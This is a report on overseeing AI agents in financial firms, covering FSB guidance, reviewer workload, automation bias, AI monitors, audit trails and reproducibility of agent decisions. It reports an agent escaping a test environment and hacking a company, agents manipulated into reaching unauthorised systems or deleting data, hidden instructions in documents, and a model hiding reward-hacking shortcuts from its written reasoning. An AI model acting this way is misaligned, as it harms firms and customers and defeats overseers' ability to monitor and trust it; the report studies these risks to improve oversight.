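| Only extracted fields without personal details reach the model | EU data protection law restricts transfers abroad | A permitted field contains a planted value |
| The lender can reconstruct the basis of each decision | US credit law and the AI Act's logging duties | The records are complete but the decision is wrong |

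The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for credit scoring systems until December 2027. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, already expects firms to consider restricting what agents can do.

Guda and colleagues prove that their final check passes a case if and only if it satisfies all five rules. The proof is short because the check looks for much the same conditions that define a compliant case. The proof assumes that every tool call and every use of the model goes through the gate, that the permissions are correct and that nobody can alter the log. They consider a path around the gate the most likely failure in practice. The proof does not cover whether the agent made the right decision about the applicant.

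About four in five cases now finish the same day. The rest go to a person and finish within a week, so some applicants may wait longer than before. The system can also handle more applications without adding reviewers for the automated cases.

The paper reports three problems. First, the agents kept applying extra checks to some applicants after the lender had dropped that requirement, because nobody had yet approved the new version of the policy for the agents' use. Internal audit discovered this, not the system's own monitoring. The paper describes the approval step inconsistently, in one place as the cause of the delay and in another as a remedy the lender introduced afterwards. Second, the developers had to rebuild every tool to accept a case number. Third, about one applicant in nine could not use the automated system because they lacked either a working phone number or an email address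 for the security check. The lender decided that a separate route for them would cost too much.

The paper is useful evidence of the burden these controls impose and how they fail in daily work, but weak evidence that they stop attackers. Guda and colleagues give no figures for attacks blocked or wrong decisions made. The lender's records are confidential, and their published code runs on invented data.

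### What JPMorgan proposes

In a July 2026 response to the FSB's consultation on AI, JPMorganChase recommended eight practices for AI agents: tracing each agent's actions, restricting its environment, defining its identity and permissions, checking actions before they take effect, setting points where it must stop or ask a person, testing it before and during use, keeping a way to halt it, and naming an accountable person.

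The two approaches share most controls but differ on how strictly to apply them. Guda and colleagues want all five rules to hold in every case, while JPMorgan wants each firm to choose controls according to the risk and asks the FSB not to expect the same ones for every agent. JPMorgan's position is reasonable, since an agent that summarises meetings doesn't need a payment cap. But as a large bank, JPMorgan also benefits from flexible guidance, and its response contains no figures or thresholds that a supervisor could check.

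JPMorgan focuses more on what happens when a service fails. An agent should recognise that something is wrong, avoid making it worse by repeating the same action, and then return to a safe state or hand the case over. For example, if a bank's confirmation of a payment is late, an agent that tries again may pay the supplier twice. Giving each instruction a unique number, and rejecting any number the payment system has already received, prevents this with little effort.

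The response describes plans more than results. JPMorgan writes that it is building these controls to support future, more advanced agents, and that "many agent-governance practices remain nascent" across the industry. It also warns that some controls depend on what outside suppliers reveal about their systems, and it wants regulators to set minimum expectations for those suppliers. Until suppliers provide that information, a bank can rely most on the limits in its own payment and customer systems.

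## How well can people supervise agents?

People supervise agents best when they see only a few cases, have the evidence in front of them and have time to disagree. But banks mostly want agents for work that involves thousands of cases. In experiments across several professions, reviewers accepted many wrong suggestions from software, and some checked less carefully when the software was more accurate. A firm can help reviewers by choosing which cases they see, but some errors will still get through.

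### Four forms of supervision

| Form | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Accepts or rejects every step before it takes effect | Takes more time than firms have |
| Approval at set triggers | Decides only when a case meets a condition the firm has defined, such as a payment above a certain amount | Misses errors that no trigger covers |
| Live monitoring | Watches the work as it happens and can stop it | The agent may act faster than anyone can follow |
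| Review afterwards | Examines some or all finished cases | Comes too late for actions that nobody can undo |

The FSB's June 2026 consultation draft on AI lists six common forms of oversight, which overlap with these. In "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a person approves every decision, which the FSB considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. In "human-on-the-loop" oversight, people step in periodically or when needed, for example when a chatbot detects that a customer is frustrated. A "kill switch" halts the system or gradually returns it to human operation. "Contestability" means customers can appeal a decision.

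Under "human-in-command", people decide how much freedom the system has and set its limits. The draft recommends this approach for highly autonomous systems such as agents. Under "AI-in-the-loop", other AI systems monitor the work and alert people.

According to the draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". An analyst reviewing the furniture importer's case has the ability only if the screen shows both birth dates as well as the agent's summary. The analyst has the authority if they can reject the case without a manager's permission. A bank that judges its analysts by the number of cases they close gives them an incentive to approve.

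### How much work people can review

Suppose a bank's agents process 2,000 customer files a day, with 50 actions per file. If a person spends two minutes approving each action, review takes 200,000 minutes, or about 3,333 hours, every day. At seven hours of review per person, the bank needs about 476 full-time reviewers, probably more than it employed before it bought the agents.

Now suppose that triggers send 3 per cent of the day's 2,000 files to people, who spend 20 minutes on each. Reviewing these 60 files takes 20 hours, or a working day for three people. If 20 of the 2,000 files contain a serious error and the triggers flag 70 per cent of those, reviewers see 14 of them. If they catch the errors in 80 per cent of those, they find about 11, and about nine go undetected.

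| Supervision | Hours a day | Serious errors caught | Serious errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 3,333 | 16 | 4 |
| Triggers that send 3% of files | 20 | About 11 | About 9 |
| A random 3% of files | 20 | About 0.5 | About 19.5 |

The table is based on the generous assumption that people who approve actions all day stay as alert as those who review 60 files. Even so, approving every action takes more than 3,300 extra hours to catch about five more errors. Reviewing the actions flagged by triggers catches more than 20 times as many errors as reviewing a random sample of the same size.

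Six of the nine errors that get through are in files that no trigger flagged. Even perfect reviewers would miss these six, so this bank would gain more from better triggers than from better reviewers. It could, for example, flag every case with a new foreign owner or every sanctions match that the agent proposes to clear. A trigger based on the agent's confidence is weaker, because an agent that has misread a birth date may still report complete confidence.

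The bank still needs to check a random sample of unflagged files, because otherwise it can't tell what the triggers miss. If staff check 40 of these files each day, which takes another 13 hours, they will find one of the six daily errors about once every ten working days. At that rate, it would take months to measure reliably how well the triggers work.

Customers' appeals also provide information, but it is one-sided. Customers will complain if the bank wrongly restricts their accounts, but not if the agent wrongly clears their sanctions matches.

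Live monitoring doesn't solve the workload problem either. The bank's agents average about three and a half actions a second over an eight-hour day. A supervisor can follow totals, such as the number of matches cleared in the past hour, but not the reasoning behind each action. The totals will reveal a sudden fault to someone who knows what a normal hour looks like, but that person must also be able to stop the work, which the staff watching Knight Capital's screen could not do.

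Software developers have moved from approving each action towards monitoring as they gained experience with agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have become better at noticing when to step in, or they may have given it harder work. A developer can also test and undo code changes, which a payments clerk often can't do with a transfer.

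Some firms make review manageable by having people approve rules instead of individual cases. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a case study from the FSB's draft, in which a large international bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each one before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent year on year, although other measures may also have contributed.

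The analysts review a short list of rules, each of which may affect many thousands of payments. This uses their time well, and they can test a proposed rule on past transactions before approving it. But if they approve a bad rule, it could block many legitimate payments.

### Do reviewers notice errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

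| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If bank reviewers caught 45 per cent of the errors they saw instead of 80 per cent, the bank in the example would catch about six of its 20 serious errors a day. Bank reviewers may well do better than that, because a date of birth is easier to read than a mammogram. But they may also do worse, because they can approve a case after reading only the summary, while a radiologist at least has to look at the scan.

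Evidence from financial staff is scarcer. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, studied about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Discrimination may be invisible in any single application, so this result doesn't show that they were careless. A bank has to look for discrimination afterwards, by comparing the results for many applicants.

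Better AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. The task resembles a bank's review of a customer, because the recruiters read documents and accepted or rejected a recommendation. A bank that upgrades its agent should therefore not assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as before, although the better agent may leave fewer errors overall.

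Long periods without a failure also make people less likely to notice one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers a flight simulator in which software monitored the engines while they handled other tasks. The volunteers noticed 82 per cent of the software's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. Volunteers who had only the engines to watch did much better. A bank that asks analysts to monitor agents while answering emails is therefore probably making a mistake.

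People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers did a simplified version of airport baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

This makes it risky to send reviewers too many harmless cases. In the example, 14 of the 60 flagged files contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of these, or about 11. Suppose the bank adds triggers that raise the number of flagged files to 200, of which 18 contain a serious error, 90 per cent of the total. If the share reviewers catch then falls to 60 per cent, they still find about 11, but review takes 67 hours a day instead of 20.

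Fatigue affects ordinary credit decisions too. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, examined 26,501 decisions by credit officers at a large bank and found that the officers approved fewer requests around midday than early or late in the working day. Baer and Schnall attribute this to tired people falling back on the easier choice, which for these officers was to refuse. When someone reviews an agent's finished case, the easier choice is usually to approve, since rejecting the case means writing reasons and redoing the work.

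The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the errors larger. The experts formed their own view before they saw the advice, which may have protected them.

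### Do explanations help reviewers?

An agent's explanation can help a reviewer find an error or make a wrong decision look sensible. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people answered questions with help from AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

Seeing how a model works has also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues found this in experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021).

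These results suggest that an agent should give reasons the reviewer can check, rather than a persuasive paragraph. For example, when an agent reports that a customer and a sanctioned person have different birth dates, it can show the two dates side by side, each with a link to the original document. The reviewer can then check the claim in seconds instead of having to trust the agent.

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as asking them to decide first or making them wait for the AI's suggestion. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. A bank could reserve them for the most important cases, for example by asking an analyst to judge a sanctions match before seeing the agent's conclusion. This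 takes longer, and tired analysts may learn to click through it.

The FSB's draft recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. It also suggests investigating reviewers who always approve the agent's recommendations. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of its work.

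A firm can measure attention more directly by planting test cases with known errors in the queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate is probably between about 67 and 89 per cent. Planted cases also make errors more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. But they take up review time, and the firm must make sure that an approved test case never reaches a real account. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases if the firm reuses the same few errors.

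Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills the work requires. The FSB's final report lists workforce deskilling as a risk, according to DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026). An analyst who has never traced a company's owners by hand may not recognize when a holding company is missing. If analysts did a few cases each week without the agent, they would keep up their skills and the bank could compare their results with the agent's.

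### How the FSB changed its advice

The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026 and its final report on 15 October. Under Sound Practice 10 in both versions, firms should match human oversight to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use.

The draft already included advice that firms should define which actions an agent may not take and which need a person's approval. Under that advice, payments above a certain value should need human approval or authorisation by two people. Firms should also decide in advance when to change the form of oversight, for example if an agent's performance falls. Staff who did not help build a system should monitor it after launch, since its developers may be slow to see its faults.

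The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 organisations and individuals who responded to the consultation, including banks, trade bodies and the campaign groups Better Markets and Finance Watch. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large financial firms, accepted most of the draft but objected to wording that might require human oversight in every case. GFMA (2026) argued that automated controls, alerts and independent testing could work better for low-risk uses than manual steps that add nothing. It wanted firms to remain accountable whichever method they chose.

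The experiments support part of this argument, because pointless reviews use up attention that people need elsewhere. The difficulty is deciding which uses are low-risk. An internal tool that summarises meetings clearly is, but an agent may rate a customer file low-risk only because it missed an owner. GFMA also suggested that business units could test and monitor low-risk uses without involving the risk and compliance departments. This would save time, but it might mean that nobody outside the unit questions how it classified the use.

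In the final report, the FSB tightened its recommendations. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, says the FSB recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and supervise higher-risk uses more intensively. The FSB attributed the changes to the responses it received, firms' growing interest in agents and agents' distinct risks. Policymakers also worried about incidents such as one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

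| | June draft | October final report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | At checkpoints for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's scope | At clear triggers based on risk |
| Intensity of oversight | Suited to each use | Suited to each use, and greater for higher-risk uses |
| Agents as "synthetic employees" | Recommended | Removed |

The final advice is close to the draft's, but it is harder for a firm to satisfy with a general promise of human oversight. An auditor can ask for the list of triggers and check whether the agent stopped when it should have. The practices remain voluntary, and a firm could choose weak triggers, such as one that stops the importer's agent before it releases the account but not before it clears the sanctions match.

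The FSB's draft practices are voluntary, but Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expected them to influence how supervisors work, because they brought together expectations that major regulators already shared. A bank that ignores the practices may therefore have to explain why at its next examination.

### Is an agent like an employee?

The June draft suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final report drops that suggestion. According to The Express Tribune, firms should instead recognise that agents don't reason like people and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

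Comparing an agent to an employee was useful for organising the controls. Banks already know how to give new employees a manager, a login, a list of permitted tasks and a trial period, and how to remove their access when they leave. An agent needs all of these, but firms often forget to remove access for software they no longer use. The comparison also reminds business units that they can't leave supervision to the IT department.

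Experience of managing people is much less helpful for predicting an agent's mistakes than an employee's. A manager who has watched an employee handle ten difficult files correctly can usually rely on that person with an easy one. But an agent that analyses a complicated trust correctly may then invent a bank charge to make the accounts balance. It might also carry out a strange instruction in a customer's letter, which an employee would probably ask a colleague about.

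Employees also differ from one another, so when one analyst misunderstands a rule, a colleague may notice. If a bank runs 50 copies of the same agent, all 50 may misunderstand the rule in the same way at the same time. A supplier can also change the model overnight, which would be like replacing every analyst in the department while keeping their names and permissions. An annual performance review would be far too slow to catch such a change.

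Professional pride and the wish for a bonus keep many employees careful, but agents have no reliable equivalent. Calling an agent an "employee" could also wrongly suggest that the agent itself is responsible.

The FSB's new wording is more accurate but gives less practical guidance. A firm could sensibly keep the human resources checklist for access and supervision, and use separate tests to find out what the agent gets wrong, since job interviews and references are unlikely to reveal this. DIGIT reports one such test from the final report, in which a large life insurer found that testers could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

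### Can AI systems monitor agents?

If people can't follow three and a half actions a second, software has to do some of the monitoring. The FSB accepts in its draft that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or done by AI, with firms and individuals still accountable. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB reasons that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and that people can't monitor every step in real time as the number of agents grows. In its *Response to Consultation*, Certavixx Technologies welcomed the draft's attention to these limits.

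In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for securities regulators, reported that some of its members were experimenting with "AI as a judge", meaning AI that assesses other AI systems.

Speed is the strongest argument for such monitors. A monitor can read every tool call, run overnight and pause a payment before it is sent. Boredom doesn't affect its review, even after a thousand harmless files. It can also detect patterns across cases that the draft recommends watching for, such as an agent starting to open customer records it doesn't need.

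The main argument against using AI monitors is that they may make the same errors as the agents they supervise. A monitor built on a similar language model may misread the same shareholder register, and an instruction hidden in a document may affect both systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, also discusses correlated failures.

In the example, six serious errors a day are in files that no trigger flags. Suppose the bank adds a monitor that reads all 1,940 of these files and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. If it also flags 80 per cent of the errors, it sends people about 44 more files a day, and they spend about 14 hours checking these to catch nearly four more errors. If the monitor shares most of the agent's blind spots and flags only 20 per cent of the errors, it sends about 40 more files, and people spend about 13 hours to catch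 one more error.

The two monitors produce almost the same number of alerts and the same amount of work, so the bank could not tell from a dashboard which one it had bought. To find out, it would have to plant known errors in the unflagged files and count how many the monitor found.

A monitor also needs supervision. Somebody has to set its thresholds, test it after each update and investigate when it stops sending alerts. GFMA points out that AI suppliers often have their own safety controls and logs, which don't work with other suppliers' systems. A bank with agents from three suppliers might therefore have to build its monitoring three times.

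Like other checkers, monitors are more useful when their evidence differs from the agent's. Ordinary code can do some of the monitoring, such as counting the customer files an agent has opened. A language model could then concentrate on what code can't judge, such as whether the written reasons for clearing a match fit the documents. If the model flags a case, a person should see the documents before the model's opinion, since reviewers may defer to the monitor as they do to the agent.

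The effect of a monitor's mistakes also depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can pause an action or send a case to a person, but can't clear a case that a trigger has already flagged, its mistakes mostly cause delays. Once a bank lets it clear flagged cases to save time, any case it clears by mistake gets no human review. A bank could also lose human review gradually, without changing the monitor's permissions, by cutting reviewers because the monitor seems reliable.

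## Can a firm reconstruct what an agent did and why?

A firm can usually establish what an agent did if its systems saved the right records at the time. Finding the cause of a mistake is harder because it often requires rerunning part of the case, and the rerun may produce a different result. The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence because it can omit what influenced the agent.

Suppose an auditor finds that the bank still rates the furniture importer low-risk, although its new foreign owner should have raised the rating to medium. The file gives the reason as "no material change in ownership". The auditor wants to know which steps the agent took, what it wrote to the record, and what caused the error, meaning what would have had to be different for the rating to be correct. The reason in the file may have led the agent to choose "low", or the agent may have written it afterwards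 to fit the rating.

### Tracing one wrong rating

Suppose the bank now splits the review among three agents. An ownership agent collects documents and registry data and passes on a summary, a screening agent checks the names, and a rating agent applies the bank's table of risk factors. An analyst approves the result. To find the cause, the auditor needs eight items from the execution trace.

| Item in the trace | What the auditor finds | What remains possible without it |
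|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The rating agent wrote "low" | An employee typed it in under a shared login |
| User authority | The KYC team started a routine review and allowed the agent to propose a rating | A manager told the agent to leave the rating alone |
| Model and prompt version | The approved model ran with the current risk table | A supplier's update or an old table changed the result |
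| Data as read at the time | The registry's reply named the foreign holding company | The registry still listed the old owner that day |
| Tool calls | The ownership agent searched for the right company number | It searched for a company with a similar name, or never searched |
| Handoffs | The summary said "two shareholders, 60 and 40 per cent" | The rating agent knew about the foreign owner and ignored it |
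| Approvals | The analyst saw only the summary and approved it in nine seconds | The analyst lowered the rating from medium |
| Final state | The customer record says "low" | The agent proposed "medium" and the database failed to save it |

With all eight items, the auditor can see that the foreign owner disappeared between the registry's reply and the summary. If any one of them is missing, at least one other explanation survives. The bank might then retrain its analysts or complain to the registry, and the summaries would go on dropping foreign owners. (If a customer's own agent had started the work, the record of user authority would also need proof of the customer's consent.)

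The trace shows where the fact went missing, but not that its absence caused the wrong rating. To test that, the bank can run the rating agent 20 times on the original summary and 20 times on one that mentions the holding company. If the agent answers "low" 19 times without the fact and "medium" 19 times with it, the omission almost certainly caused the error. If it answers "low" either way, something else is also wrong, perhaps the risk table. The bank should then find out why the fact was omitted, because somebody may have told the ownership agent to keep its summaries under 50 words.

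The same fault has probably affected other customers. If the bank saved its handoffs, it can search for every case in which the registry listed a foreign owner but the summary left it out. Otherwise, it has to redo the reviews.

Software is not yet good at working out why an agent failed without human help. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a 2025 test by Zhang, Yin and colleagues on failed runs by groups of agents. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5 per cent of runs, but it found the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. The tasks weren't financial, and newer models may do better, but a bank shouldn't expect a chatbot to find the cause of a failure just from a trace.

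### Is the record complete?

An agent's saved record can look orderly and still leave out important steps. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two small models on simple reconciliation cases and then deleted tool calls from the saved records. Repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from each. A check for required tool names caught the deletions in only 24 of 48 records, since the other cases did not require any tools. Comparing each record with a second one, made as each tool finished, caught the deletions in all 48.

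The bank should therefore record tool calls where they take effect, as well as in the agent's software. The single gate in Guda and colleagues' lending system would be a natural place to do this. In Khatchadourian's test, both records came from the same program, so a fault in that program could have left a call out of both. A registry's own log of the bank's queries would be more independent.

Ren and colleagues rank evidence in a similar way. From lowest to highest, their ranking is the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence, the firm's internal logs, reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model's internal workings, and outside confirmation such as a broker's statement. In their invented example, an agent's figure for its holding is 3,000 shares, but the broker's records show 2,800. The agent's log would not reveal the difference, however detailed it was.

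A record that an agent can edit is also no more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did. US broker-dealer rules already require electronic records to be kept so that any alteration leaves a trace, but Ren and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether these rules cover prompts and an agent's memory.

### Why a rerun may not give the same answer

An auditor who reruns the importer's review today would query the current registry, which may list yet another owner. To avoid this, the bank can feed the agent the registry replies it saved during the original review. But if the agent searches under a different name on the second run, the bank has no saved reply to give it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends deciding in advance how to handle such requests, and resetting any records the agent changed on the earlier run.

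Language models also choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, but answers can vary even at zero, when the model should always choose the most likely next word. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, because its results depended on how many requests the server processed together. In the paper's own tests on financial tasks, two small models repeated their answers exactly at temperature zero, while a much larger one did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs.

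Khatchadourian and Franco go too far in concluding that small models suit regulated work better, because they counted any difference in wording as a failure and had only 16 runs per condition.

Auditors care more about whether an agent repeats its decision and the steps behind it. In July 2026, Khatchadourian tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 invented cases each, half of them compliance alerts and half errors in financial data. Each model ran every case three times, and 570 of the 600 runs produced usable comparisons.

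| What Khatchadourian compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, the values sent to them and the results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Each percentage is the share of runs that matched the most common result for their case, averaged across cases. With three runs per case, that share can't fall below 33 per cent, so the figures in the bottom row are quite close to the minimum. Some of the variation is harmless, such as different wording in a note to a colleague. But on one run of one case, Claude searched for earlier repairs of the same data error and found nothing, while on the other two runs it used a slightly different search term and found a record of 50 earlier cases. Claude decided to escalate on all three runs.

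The steps can differ in more serious ways too. In the older experiments in *Replayable Financial Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4 decided in three runs to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one of them. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

As with pass^k, the result also depends on the number of runs. An agent that gives its usual answer 90 per cent of the time has about a 73 per cent chance of giving the same answer in all of three runs, but only about a 43 per cent chance in all of eight. A supplier that reports "fully consistent" results should say how many runs it did.

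Updates cause a different problem, because the model that made the decision may no longer exist. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) gave the same 32 invented financial cases to four successive versions of Claude Opus, released over 185 days. The second version reached the same decisions as the first, but the third decided three cases differently, each time more cautiously. The fourth also changed some decisions, but on different cases from the third. Anthropic had also stopped letting customers set the temperature for Claude Opus 5, so a bank that relied on that setting could not use it in a rerun.

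This kind of failure can happen without randomness. Han trained a simple statistical credit model on 5,808 records, then retrained it on 7,745 with the same five variables and decision thresholds. Each version always gave the same result for the same input, and the two were about equally accurate overall, but 23 of 1,937 applicants got a different decision after retraining. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the 0.55 threshold for denial. The old model refused the application and the new one referred it to a person, so a firm can't use the new model to explain the old refusal.

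### When the arrangement of agents changes the policy

Han argues that orchestration acts as a hidden layer of policy. A bank's written rules may set out when to refuse a loan, but the outcome also depends on which agents receive the application, in what order, and what each passes on. If an engineer adds an agent that summarises documents, the bank may begin refusing different people even though nobody has changed the lending rules or the model.

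Han ran 32 cases through a single agent and through a group of ten, using the same small open model at temperature zero. The cases covered credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. In the group, only three agents read the original case. The other seven worked from other agents' reports, and the last one made the decision. Each setup made the same decisions every time it was run, but the two setups' decisions matched in only 16 of the 32 cases.

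Han's explanation is that each handoff can lose information about the case and none can restore it. If every handoff preserves at most 90 per cent of the relevant information, at most 59 per cent (0.9^5) remains after five handoffs. This assumes that later agents see only the reports passed to them. If the importer's rating agent had been able to open the registry's reply, it could have recovered the missing owner.

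When Han used longer chains of 50 agents on 32 real credit applications, decisions became more repeatable, partly because the chains almost stopped distinguishing between applicants. A chain using one small model refused 30 of the applications, and a chain using a slightly larger model referred 30 to a person. In the most extreme case, a single agent at temperature zero approved all 32 applications on every run, with identical records each time. A bank that monitored only repeatability would have given this agent a perfect score, even though the older credit model had refused 12 of these applicants.

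These results show that the arrangement of agents can matter, but not how much in a real bank. The main comparison used a model with three billion parameters, far weaker than the models banks buy. A model that can barely tell good applications from bad ones may be easy to sway either way. Adding agents also gave the model more text to read and more calls to make, so the handoffs may not explain the whole effect. Han found a similar loss of distinctions in a leading commercial model, but only with 40 agents, whereas Allianz's system for spoiled-food claims has seven.

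Even if the effect is much smaller, a bank should treat a new arrangement of agents as a change to the decision process and rerun a set of past cases before using the new arrangement. Such a rerun would have exposed the disagreement in Han's experiment with very little effort.

### Should authority depend on evidence?

Han defines the "Verifiability Gap" as the difference between the evidence a decision requires and the evidence the firm has kept. Han proposes letting an agent do only what the firm could later substantiate. A firm would renew an agent's authorisation whenever the model, the orchestration or the saved evidence changed materially, instead of waiting for an annual review. It would also keep everything needed to rerun the decision, including the model, its settings, the tools' replies, the handoffs and the policy thresholds.

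Mathematically, the saved record must contain at least as much information as an auditor would need, beyond the final decision, to identify the process behind it. If four equally likely sequences of steps could have produced the "low" rating, the record must hold at least two bits to distinguish them. More logging helps only if it captures the steps that matter, since a bank could store millions of bits about server temperatures and still not know which sequence occurred.

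The saved old version of Han's statistical credit model reproduced the refusal exactly. Han could also test the stated reasons by changing one factor at a time, and in all three tests the decision changed as those reasons implied. A bank could easily do this with a small model of its own.

A firm can't reconstruct what an agent did and why if the agent uses a commercial language model that runs only on the supplier's computers. Han suggests running a model locally or delegating less. But a local model may be less capable, so the firm could make more mistakes even though it can explain them better. That trade-off might be worthwhile for refusing mortgages but not for sorting routine payment queries.

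Han also gives replay too much weight. Nobody can rerun a human underwriter's decision either, and banks have long managed with good files. If the trace contains the registry's reply and the summary, the auditor can show that the summary left out the foreign owner, even if the model is no longer available. Without the model, though, the bank can't test how it would have responded to the correct summary.

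Renewed authorisation is sensible if the work is proportionate. A bank could rerun a few hundred saved cases after each supplier update and send any changed decisions to a person. A full committee review after every update would be slow and might lead staff to avoid useful updates. Han did not test the remedy in a firm, so its cost and effect on audits are unknown. The saved cases would also contain a lot of personal data that the bank would have to protect.

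### Can a firm believe the agent's reasons?

An agent's written reasoning is text that the model produces, just like its answer, and it may not list everything that affected the answer. Training that rewards reasoning for looking acceptable can make that reasoning a less accurate record.

In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a good score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4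 per cent.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalised run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A bank could create the same problem by training an agent to write explanations that its compliance reviewers like.

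The most relevant study of financial decisions is *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* by AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025). They asked models to classify financial data and explain which inputs mattered, then used a statistical method to estimate how much each input had affected the answers. According to Ren and colleagues, the explanations did not match the estimates. In the importer's case, the equivalent would be an agent citing the ownership structure when its rating was based on the customer's country. However, the estimates describe patterns across many cases and can't prove what happened in a single one.

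Written reasons can also mislead a second model. In one of Khatchadourian's banking tests, a model decided whether an agent could grant a customer an expired referral offer. It approved the offer in 18 of 20 attempts when it could see the agent's reasons and in 1 of 20 when it could not. Another model blocked the offer every time. This was a single chosen task, and removing the reasons also shortened the text, so the result is only a warning, but it suggests that a checking model should first judge the documents without the agent's argument.

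The reasoning is still worth keeping, because even at the end of Google's run, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning. A stated reason is best treated as a lead to check. If the importer's agent's stated reason for choosing "low" is that ownership had not changed, the bank can tell it that ownership did change and see whether the rating changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably did not determine the rating.

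### What researchers have neglected

A November 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues sorted studies of trading agents by the investment stage they observe, the risk they address, when a firm would use the method and how good the evidence is. Books and records (an agent's internal record of its holdings and its memory of the market) received the least attention of the six investment stages. Audit, incident review and examination by supervisors were the least studied uses, and only two studies addressed any of them.

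None of the studies recorded more than three of the five things that Ren and colleagues consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: the inputs with their times, the reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version, and any human intervention. Researchers most often saved the agent's reasoning and the inputs, which are the easiest to capture, and rarely saved approvals or outside confirmation.

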